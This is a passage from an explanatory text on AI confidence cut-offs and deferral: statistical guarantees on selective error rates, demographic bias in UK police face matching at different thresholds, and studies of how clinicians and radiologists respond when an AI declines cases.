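Halving keeps k to about log₂ m. With 8,192 labelled cases, the search takes 13 steps, so each bound may fail only 0.4% of the time. A cut-off then needs about 5,600 accepted cases without an error to meet a target error rate of 0.1%, instead of 3,000.

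The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selective error rate on future cases will be at or below the target. This probability is over the draw of the labelled cases. If many hospitals each drew their own sample and ran the algorithm with δ = 5%, at most about 5% of them would get a cut-off that is too loose, and a hospital could not tell whether it was one of them.

**Learn then Test**, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, extends the idea beyond a single cut-off. The organisation lists candidate settings in advance, such as pairs of cut-offs, one for clearing patients and one for raising alarms. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and keeps the setting only if the labelled cases give strong evidence against that hypothesis. To allow for many tests, it can divide δ equally among them. Or it can test the settings in a fixed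 order, usually from strictest to loosest, using the full δ for each test and stopping at the first setting it can't keep. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the settings it keeps meet the target, so it can choose the one with the highest coverage.

Gogulapati's study divided δ equally in this way among 315 rules, with a target error rate of 5%. With 1,000 labelled images, the chosen cut-off accepted 846 of them, including 15 errors. The upper bound on the error rate would have been about 2.7% for a single rule fixed in advance. Allowing for 315 rules raised it to 4.0%, still below the target. The cut-off accepted 84.8% of the 10,000 test images, and 2.1% of those were wrong. With the same model and scores, the certified coverage was 80.6% using 500 labelled images and 70.8% using 250. Labelling 1,000 images instead of 250 therefore let the system handle 14 more cases in every 100.

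**Conformal risk control**, by Angelopoulos, Bates, Fisch and colleagues, makes a weaker promise that takes less data. It needs a measure of harm that can only fall as the cut-off rises. The selective error rate doesn't qualify, because raising the cut-off can remove more correct answers than errors. The share of all arriving cases on which the system acts and is wrong does qualify. With n labelled cases, the organisation picks the lowest cut-off for which

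(errors accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the method can accept up to 9 errors. The extra 1 stands for the next case, which might be an error. The method guarantees that the error rate, averaged over all the samples the organisation might have drawn, is at or below the target. Any one sample may give a cut-off whose error rate exceeds the target, and the method has no δ to limit how often this happens.

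The error rate also depends on which images are counted. If a system clears 20% of images and wrongly clears 1% of all images, 5% of the cleared images are errors. A hospital more worried about missed patients can apply the method only to labelled cases of the disease and limit the share of them that the system clears.

| Method | What it limits | When the limit may fail | Error-free cases needed for a limit of 0.1% |
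|---|---|---|---:|
| One cut-off fixed in advance | Selective error rate | 5% of samples | 3,000 accepted |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv, 8,192 labelled cases | Selective error rate | 5% of samples | 5,600 accepted |
| Learn then Test, 315 settings, δ divided equally | Any chosen error rate | 5% of samples | 8,700 accepted |
| Conformal risk control | Errors as a share of all cases | Holds only on average over samples | 999 in total |

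Conformal risk control grew out of conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. That rate is an average over all cases, so single-answer sets, which an organisation might act on automatically, can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose that on 1,000 yes/no cases the system gives one answer 800 times and "yes or no" 200 times. "Yes or no" always includes the right answer, so all 50 errors allowed by the 95% rate fall among the 800 single answers, and 6.25% of those are wrong.

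### How certificates mislead

A simpler approach is to pick the lowest cut-off at which the error rate on the labelled cases meets the target, without calculating an upper bound on the true error rate. Zhou and Wang's June 2026 audit, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, describes this as common in practice. In their simulations with 200 labelled cases and a 5% target, the true error rate was above the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

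Even a single cut-off with a sample error rate of exactly 5% has roughly an even chance of a true error rate above 5%. Searching for the lowest cut-off that meets the target raises that chance, because it tends to select one for which the sample happened to contain unusually few errors.

Zhou and Wang then tested two kinds of real detectors: some that detect faults in machines by sound, and others that identify AI-generated images. When they split the data at random, the simple rule exceeded its target in up to 68% of splits. Rules with a proper upper bound did so in only 2 of 3,000 runs, although δ was set to allow 10%.

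The number of cases needed to certify an error rate depends on the bound. When an organisation searches over 200 cut-offs, the Hoeffding bound, an older formula that works for many kinds of data, needs 380 error-free accepted cases to certify an error rate of at most 10%, while the exact bound needs 73. An organisation with only 200 labelled cases that used the Hoeffding bound would therefore have to decline every case, even if its detector were perfect.

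Detector quality also matters. With a target of 20%, the exact bound let the image detector decide 10% of cases, while the simple rule let it decide 47% but exceeded the target in 44% of splits. At the same target, the certified rules declined every case for the weak fault detectors. This is arguably correct, since those detectors could not reliably separate their errors from their correct answers.

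Random splits also ensure that the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same mix. All the certificates above assume this, but a real deployment does not guarantee it. To test the effect of a change in the mix, Zhou and Wang simulated six groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the scores detected them. They chose the cut-off on three groups and applied it to the other three. With a target of 10%, the exact bound failed in none of 100 trials on mixed groups but in 27 on new groups. Coverage fell only from 64% to 62%, so an operator who monitored coverage alone would not have noticed the failures.

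The failures came from a few difficult groups. At one certified cut-off for the image detector, the average share of fakes among the images it accepted as real met the 20% target, but the share was 0% to 2% for two image generators and 23% to 30% for two others, one of which was Midjourney. The certificate never failed when the new data included at most one of the three hardest generators, but it failed every time the data included all three. Among the machines, valves accounted for essentially all the failures.

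The audit also tested a repair that calculates a separate cut-off for each group in the labelled data and applies the strictest one to everybody. It mostly worked. In the simulation, failures fell from 27% to 1% at the 10% target and from 30% to 7% at the 20% target. But coverage, the share of cases the system decides, fell from 62% to 2% at the 10% target, which makes the system hardly worth running, and from 90% to 28% at the 20% target. On the AI-generated images, coverage fell from 70% to 3% at the 40% target.

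Some of this loss arises because each simulated group had only 200 labelled cases. With thousands, the bounds would be tighter. The simulated groups also differed greatly from one another, and with the real image detector, new generators caused failures in only 2% to 6% of trials at targets of 10% and 20%. But more data would not remove the main cause of the loss, which is that the most difficult group sets the cut-off for all the others.

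If a hospital knows which scanner took each image, it can avoid this by giving each scanner its own certified cut-off. The easy scanners then keep most of their coverage, but certifying a 0.1% limit requires at least 3,000 cleared, labelled images from each scanner. None of these methods provides a guarantee for a scanner with no labelled images, and neither does applying the strictest cut-off from the other scanners.

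## One cut-off, unequal errors: police face matching

A hospital can give each scanner its own cut-off, but setting separate cut-offs for groups of people is much harder. A single cut-off can expose some groups to far more errors than others. A well-documented example is the software UK police use to search the Police National Database for the faces of unknown suspects.

### How a face search works

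The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Police run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or a phone. The software compares this photograph, called a probe, with those in the database, scores each one for similarity, and lists the highest-scoring photographs that pass the cut-off. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any apparent match to an investigator. The cut-off therefore determines which candidates the police see. If no photograph passes it, the investigation continues without a lead from the software.

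The score is one algorithm's measure of how similar two faces are, on a scale its developer chose. For the current software, made by Cognitec, useful cut-offs lie between about 0.7 and 0.9. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, covers a replacement whose scores ran from about 1,000 to almost 19,000. A score of 0.9 is easy to misread as a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person, whereas a score of 3,500 is clearly not a probability.

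Figures from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, show how wrong this reading can be. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which use different software, had a cut-off of 0.6 in 2024–25, and 2,067 of their 2,077 alerts (99.5%) were correct. On Cognitec's scale, 0.7 is so lenient that a third of test searches for people who weren't in the database still returned a match.

Testers describe a face search with two rates. The true positive identification rate, which corresponds to sensitivity, is the share of searches that return the right person when the database contains that person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return somebody when the database doesn't contain the person in the probe image.

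As with the X-ray alarms, the chance that a given match is correct depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which here is the share of probes that show people in the database. With a true positive rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 2.7%, 97% of the searches that return a result include the right person if half of the probes show people in the database, but 66% do if one probe in 20 does.

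### The October 2025 test

The most detailed evidence on the current software is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. The test database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had added to the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs were not in it.

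With no cut-off, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a cut-off it also returns somebody for everyone who isn't in the database. The table shows the effect of adding a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Right person returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
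| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a cut-off of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate also varied by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

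The likely explanation is that the algorithm gives higher similarity scores, on average, to pairs of different Black women than to pairs of different white men. A fair number of pairs of Black women then reach 0.80 by coincidence, while hardly any pairs of white men do.

Whether a higher cut-off makes the software fairer depends on the measure. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white subjects shrinks from 39 percentage points to about 5, but the ratio between them grows from about 4 to more than 100. The ratio at 0.80 is very uncertain because the standard error of the rate for white subjects is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all their false positives came from one volunteer. The gap in percentage points is a better guide to how many people the errors affect, and it falls with every increase in the cut-off.

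At 0.90 there were no false positives, but misses became unequal across racial groups. The software returned the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. Black men had the lowest rate, at 83.0%, although they had few false positives at 0.80. A false positive can lead police to suspect an innocent person whose photograph is in the database, while a miss mainly harms victims whose cases the police fail to solve.

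Separate cut-offs for each group could in principle even out the false positive rates. But the police would have to classify each unknown face by ethnicity and sex before searching, which would introduce new errors and probably lead to legal challenges. Even at a cut-off of 0.85, Black women would have a higher false positive rate (1.2%) than white women have at 0.80 (0.1%).

The demographic mix of the probes also affects who is wrongly listed, and the National Physical Laboratory concludes that it can matter more than bias in the algorithm. The laboratory estimated who the top false candidates would be if the probes had the same mix as the people police arrest. With a cut-off of 0.70, white men would be the largest group, at 29% of the false candidates, though they account for 69% of arrests. Asian men would make up 27% of the false candidates but account for 7% of arrests, and Black women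 would make up 9% but account for 1%.

These rates don't carry over directly to the real database, which is about 100 times larger. Every extra photograph is another chance of a coincidental match. If false positives grew in proportion to the number of photographs, the 0.2% rate at the 0.85 threshold would become roughly 20%. At 0.90, there were no false positives in 3,914 searches, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be about 0.08%, which would become about 8% in the real database. These figures are rough, partly because the real database has a different mix of people, but they are a reason not to assume that a 0.90 threshold would prevent all false positives in police use. The test photographs were also mostly clear and well framed, so the software may miss many more people when the probe is a blurred image from a security camera.

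### Raised in September, lowered in October

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe what followed, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the next month.

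At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. This is a much larger drop than the laboratory's test would suggest, since moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 correct identifications in every 100. The missing results probably included both matches to the wrong people, which were little loss, and correct matches that scored low because the photographs were poor, which were real leads. The two percentages cannot show which kind was more common. The forces would have had to follow up a sample of results that passed the old cut-off but not the new one, and count how many were correct.

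The forces argue that a match is only a lead. An operator and an investigator both check it, so a false candidate may take a few minutes of their time, while a missed match may leave a violent offender unidentified. Under the cost formulas, quick and reliable reviews do justify a low cut-off. The council's documents also state that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

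Critics say this is weak reassurance. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match, and an arrest is not the only harm. In a separate case involving live cameras, the Metropolitan Police detained Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for 30 minutes until he proved who he was. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the force's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The association of elected police and crime commissioners, APCC (2025), attributed the absence of known harm to luck rather than design.

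The secrecy drew criticism too. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Home Office replied that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a new algorithm. It also asked inspectors to examine how forces use the searches, and the police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office's *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" at the setting the police use.

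Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey what that setting was. But the Home Office says the software returns a match in over 99% of searches when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only cut-offs of about 0.80 or below achieve this. If the Home Office took its figure from those results, the police were using a cut-off at which at least one in ten test searches for Black women who were not in the database returned the wrong person.

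Investigators face pressure to lower a cut-off because they notice immediately when a search returns nothing, but may never hear about an innocent person whom another force questioned because of a false match. Senior officials can add to the pressure. In 2025, before the bias became public, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports. An operator judged by the number of leads will tend to choose a lower cut-off than one who also has to count the false matches.

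### A shorter watchlist instead of a higher cut-off

Live face recognition scans the face of everyone who walks past a camera and compares it with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Police choose the length of this list, so they can reduce false alerts by shortening it, without changing the cut-off.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) replayed video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff, during which volunteers had walked past the cameras nearly 4,000 times. With a watchlist of 180,000 photographs and a cut-off of 55, which some deployments have used, the system produced seven false alerts. The laboratory then calculated the rates for shorter lists, assuming that a list one tenth as long produces one tenth as many false alerts.

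| Watchlist | Cut-off | Listed people recognised | False alert rate | False alerts per 100,000 passers-by |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18,000 | 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 53 |
| 18,000 | 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 18 |
| 18,000 | 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| 1,800 | 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 19,000 | 5 |
| 1,800 | 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 57,000 | 2 |

A police force with 18,000 people on its list and a cut-off of 50 can cut its false alerts from 53 to 5 in two ways. It can raise the cut-off to 60 and miss another 5% of the listed people who walk past. Or it can keep the cut-off and shorten the list to 1,800, which still recognises 91.7% of the people on it but stops the search for the other 16,200. The second option is a scope limit, and it is better if the police can tell which people are most dangerous or most likely to be in the area. Some real lists are already short. *Live facial recognition deployment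 in November 2025*, a government data release, records lists of 1,942 and 4,867 people at the port of Holyhead. It also gives the cut-off, 0.64, so publishing this setting is evidently possible.

The length of the watchlist can also affect whether the system passes a fairness test. At a cut-off of 50, Black women had the highest false alert rate. The laboratory estimates their rate at about 1 in 370 with a list of 18,000 and 1 in 3,700 with a list of 1,800. Police guidance suggests the rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, so the laboratory calls the system inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. With the shorter list, everybody would have far fewer false alerts, but Black women would still have about five times as many as the average.

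At a cut-off of 55, the laboratory considers the system equitable with either list because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equality because only three volunteers, two Black and one Asian, had false alerts at that setting, and the report notes that this is too few to reveal a difference. The rates in the table also depend on those few alerts, and nobody measured those rates with the shorter lists.

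Small error rates still matter when police scan millions of faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that cameras in London made 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026. With that many scans, a false-alert rate of 1 in 5,700 would produce about 300 false alerts, and a rate of 1 in 57,000 would produce about 30. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding potential accuracy and bias risks.

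### How declining cases can widen gaps

Unequal errors also occur outside face matching. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, found that declining uncertain cases can widen the accuracy gap between groups even while average accuracy improves.

This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut that works for one group and fails for another. Suppose a lung model has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. It does well on patients whose X-rays fit that pattern. On the others, such as untreated patients with a collapsed lung and no tube, it is often wrong and confident. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group:

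| | Right, no cut-off | Wrong, no cut-off | Accuracy | Right, with cut-off | Wrong, with cut-off | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortcut works | 900 | 100 | 90% | 830 | 20 | 98% |
| Shortcut fails | 600 | 400 | 60% | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| **Both** | **1,500** | **500** | **75%** | **1,230** | **320** | **79%** |

In the first group, most of the errors have low scores, so the cut-off removes them. In the second group, it removes more right answers than wrong ones. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 79%, but the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to about 41, which the hospital will not notice unless it looks at each group separately.

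A later survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), notes that a model's accuracy with no cut-off strongly indicates how large these disparities will be. To reduce them, Jones and colleagues tried training the model to do well on the group where it does worst. They found that a cut-off can still work well if the model is already equally accurate for every group without one.

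The police software shows the limits of that condition. With no cut-off, it found nearly everyone who was in the test database and returned a wrong person for everyone who was not, with almost no difference between groups. Differences appeared only once a cut-off was applied, because some groups had higher scores than others. Jones and colleagues studied accuracy among the cases a model decides, and left unequal coverage to future research. An organisation should therefore compare both error rates and coverage across groups at the cut-off it intends to use.

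### Inspectors, a new algorithm and new laws

The forces' argument for a low cut-off relies on people checking every match, but in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some did not check properly. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings, drawing on coverage in the Guardian. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead that required further enquiries before they acted on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

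These findings weaken the claim that review makes the cut-off unimportant, although they do not show how often the checks fail, and the inspectors said over-reliance occurred in only a few cases. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, also says that police are not logging these searches. If so, a person who wrongly becomes a suspect may never find out why, and the absence of reported wrongful arrests is even less reassuring.

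The data regulator's audits of several forces also found a "mixed picture" of compliance with data protection rules, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that compliance was better for live face recognition than for retrospective searches.

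The replacement algorithm, by the French company Idemia, may make it much easier to choose a cut-off. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and a database of about the same size. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false match was 3,051, so any cut-off between them gave no errors for any group.

Outside that range, results again differed between groups. At a cut-off of 7,727, the software found 98.3% of Asian men but only 90.2% of Black women. At 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although that difference could be due to chance in a test with so few people. A database of 19 million photographs will contain closer lookalikes, and poor probes will lower the scores of true matches, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could narrow or disappear in police use. If it does, the police will again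 have to choose between false matches and misses.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) now calls this algorithm "without bias". The department's earlier wording, that the algorithm can be used at settings with no significant variation between groups, was more accurate. In late 2025 the Home Office expected the new software to be in operation in 2026, but it now says forces can start using the software in 2027.

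The same announcement, on 4 November 2026, sets out plans for new laws. Police would have to follow a legal code of practice and use technology that has been independently tested, including for bias by age, gender and race. They could use live face recognition only where they believe wanted people may be present. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that this body will take over and expand the work of existing regulators. This should help with a problem reported in Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026). The biometrics commissioner, William Webster, said in a letter in May that forces were buying such systems without fully understanding them.

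The announcement does not mention cut-offs. The results of a bias test apply only to the cut-off and database size used in the test, so a force could pass at one setting and then lower the cut-off when leads ran short, as happened in 2024. To prevent this, the code of practice would have to cover the setting as well as the software, and require new evidence on each group before anyone changes the setting.

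## What happens to the cases the AI declines

To estimate how well a hospital would do with a cut-off, researchers usually take past answers from the AI and from doctors on the same cases. They use the AI's answer where its score passes the cut-off and the doctor's answer everywhere else. But the doctors gave those answers in a workflow without AI, so researchers are assuming that people who receive a declined case decide as well as they would if the system did not exist.

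### How clinicians react when the AI declines

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient can have more than one of these, and each has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions, one for each condition.

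The 45 cases came from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to settle the diagnoses. Each clinician saw nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's scores and 134 to see all except those most likely to mislead. In place of each withheld score, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you". They had earlier been required to confirm that this message could appear whether or not the AI had predicted the condition.

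The results below cover only the decisions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The wrong advice did clear harm through automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's recommendations. Withholding the advice removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating this illness may do more harm than overtreating it.

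The study suggests two explanations but cannot distinguish between them. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and so seemed more likely. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 points among those who had, so training might help. But the clinicians who had used the tools were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

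The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold, and only about a tenth of those 28 were right. This separates the clinicians' reactions from the quality of the cut-off, but a real cut-off would have to be set without knowing the diagnoses. It would let some confident errors through and withhold many correct predictions, so it would probably help less. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference from the baseline. Clinicians may also take less care over an online survey than over a patient.

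A hospital could set the cut-off too high if it measures its reviewers' error rate when they work without the AI and uses that rate in the cut-off formula. It should instead measure the rate on cases the AI has declined, with the message on the screen.

### What to tell the reviewer

An earlier experiment found that telling people an AI had declined a case helped them judge it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI had declined. Some photographs came with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's prediction, some with both and some with neither.

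People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with only the note. Bondi and colleagues think the note may have led people to concentrate harder. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy on average. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Seeing only the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the AI was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points where the AI was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

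Differences between the two studies could explain why the announcement helped in one and did harm in the other. The wildlife task had a single question, and a note that the AI had deferred could not suggest an answer. The clinicians saw scores for some conditions and not for others, so they could take a missing score to mean that the condition was absent. A system that reports on several conditions at once therefore seems riskier. Making clinicians assess each condition does not appear to be enough to prevent this harm, because Jabbour and colleagues' participants had to rate the likelihood of all three.

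It may be better to show the AI's view only after the reviewer has answered. The pilot on spinal MRI reports described earlier worked this way, and all 20 participants became more accurate.

Reviewers who see the confidence score can also learn how far to trust it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer and its confidence in each of 50 rounds and asked whether the AI was right. When the AI was overconfident, their judgments were correct 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. When it was underconfident, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a likely error, people reached only 69%, and 44% of them never properly learned the pattern.

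These were very good conditions for learning. Participants found out immediately whether they were right, while a radiologist may wait years to learn that a patient had cancer, or never find out. The AI's confidence scores also differed clearly between right and wrong answers. Reviewers of declined cases see only the scores below the cut-off, which may distinguish right answers from wrong ones much less well. A low score could also make a competent reviewer hesitate. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the AI's.

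### Learning to defer

A confidence cut-off selects the cases on which the AI is likely to be wrong, whether or not a person would do better. Methods known as "learning to defer" instead select the cases on which a person is likely to do better than the AI. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of image | AI is right | Radiologist is right | Errors avoided per 100 reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blurred | 60% | 62% | 2 |
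| Shows an implant | 85% | 97% | 12 |

A cut-off of 0.80 on a calibrated score would send the blurred images to the radiologists and leave the images with implants to the AI. If the radiologists have time for only 100 images, they would prevent six times as many errors by reading the implant images as by reading the blurred ones.

To train such a rule, a developer needs past cases that include the AI's output, a person's decision and the right answer. Some methods train the AI and the referral rule together. Others train just the rule, which is often the only option for a hospital that has bought a finished product.

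The result to optimise is the error rate of the whole arrangement:

joint error rate = (AI errors on accepted cases + human errors on declined cases) ÷ all cases.

The selective error rate, which leaves out the declined cases, usually keeps falling as the system declines more of them, but the joint error rate may not. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues measured how well AI models and doctors jointly classified ovarian tumours, using ultrasound images from 3,652 patients and the opinions of 66 doctors, about 14 for each examination. Like the AI, the doctors made more errors where the AI was unsure, but they still did better than the AI on the least certain cases.

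Referring those cases improved the joint result up to a point, after which further referrals made it worse. That point depended on how the researchers calculated confidence. The best result came when the AI decided 95% of the cases with temperature scaling, but 60% with another method. On images from scanner makes absent from the training data, the best combinations beat both the doctors and the AI by about 4% on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are true. They also used 75% less of the doctors' time. However, Konuk and colleagues combined separate readings afterwards, so their results depend on the assumption Jabbour and colleagues tested.

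### CoDoC

Google researchers developed CoDoC, an early example for medical images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which is designed to work with any existing AI that gives a score. CoDoC learns a rule in four steps.

1. Collect past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
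2. Sort them into four groups by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician was right, and estimate how the AI's scores are distributed in each group.
3. At each score, calculate whether the clinician or the AI does better, given how much a missed disease matters relative to a false alarm.
4. Refer the band of scores in which the clinician does better, and let the AI decide the rest.

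When there are few past cases, many bands fit them equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimated distributions, which leaves a single best band. On a small US dataset, smoothing did better than searching for the band with the best past results, but with plenty of data the two approaches performed almost identically.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists read each examination and a third may settle disagreements. At the same cancer detection rate, CoDoC reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7 and recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The paper reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities it gives, 96.1% and 96.9%, correspond to a reduction of about 20%.

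For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, the researchers combined radiologists with five commercial AI systems. With three of them, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. With the two best systems, it brought no improvement. Even when the researchers allowed the rule up to ten score bands and fitted it to the test cases themselves, it hardly improved on those two systems. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it builds a review queue. If a rule fitted to the test cases can't improve on the AI alone, no other cut-off on the AI's score will improve on it either.

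All of these results come from simulations on past data. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. The radiologists had read the images without knowing that an AI had declined them, and nobody knows whether they would have missed more cancers if they had been told.

### Trials in live breast screening

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a similar system in routine use at 12 German sites, with about 460,000 women. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal and marked 1.5% as highly suspicious. It gave no prediction on the rest. Radiologists still read every examination. With the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

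The groups were not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some opened it mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal, so the researchers corrected for this statistically. They also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

That calculation may be too optimistic, because it counts only the cancers that radiologists found despite the "normal" tag. In the group with the software, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 1 in about 7,700. In the group without it, where neither radiologist used the AI-supported viewer for the report, they found 25 among 107,164, or 1 in about 4,300. The numbers are small, the groups differed in other ways, and some radiologists in the second group may have seen the tag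 in their worklist before they chose the other viewer. But automation bias would also produce this pattern, so the tag may have made radiologists less watchful and led them to miss some cancers.

A radiologist sees a warning about a suspicious examination only after judging the examination to be normal. Eisemann and colleagues say this limits automation bias. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Later follow-up will make it clearer whether they were right to reject the other 1,156.

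Two British studies also left every decision to people. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers reviewed any examination that the ordinary readers had cleared but the AI flagged. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing the second reader with Google's software would cut reading time by 32%, but this estimate also comes from a simulation. The live part of that study, at 12 sites, did not affect patients' care. The Spanish trial described earlier came closer to real deferral because its AI strategy left 64% of examinations unread, but two radiologists also read every examination in the standard way.

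### When reviewers cannot keep up

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a day. If it raises the cut-off so that coverage falls from 90% to 80%, the AI makes only 11% fewer decisions, but the number of reviews doubles from 100 to 200. If the reviewers can handle 150, the backlog grows by 50 cases a day. After 20 days, 1,000 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait almost a week. In general, with N cases a day and capacity for K reviews, coverage has to be at least

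1 − K/N,

or 85% in this example. In practice it should be somewhat higher. At exactly 85% the reviewers have no spare time, so they can catch up after a busy day only if a quiet one follows.

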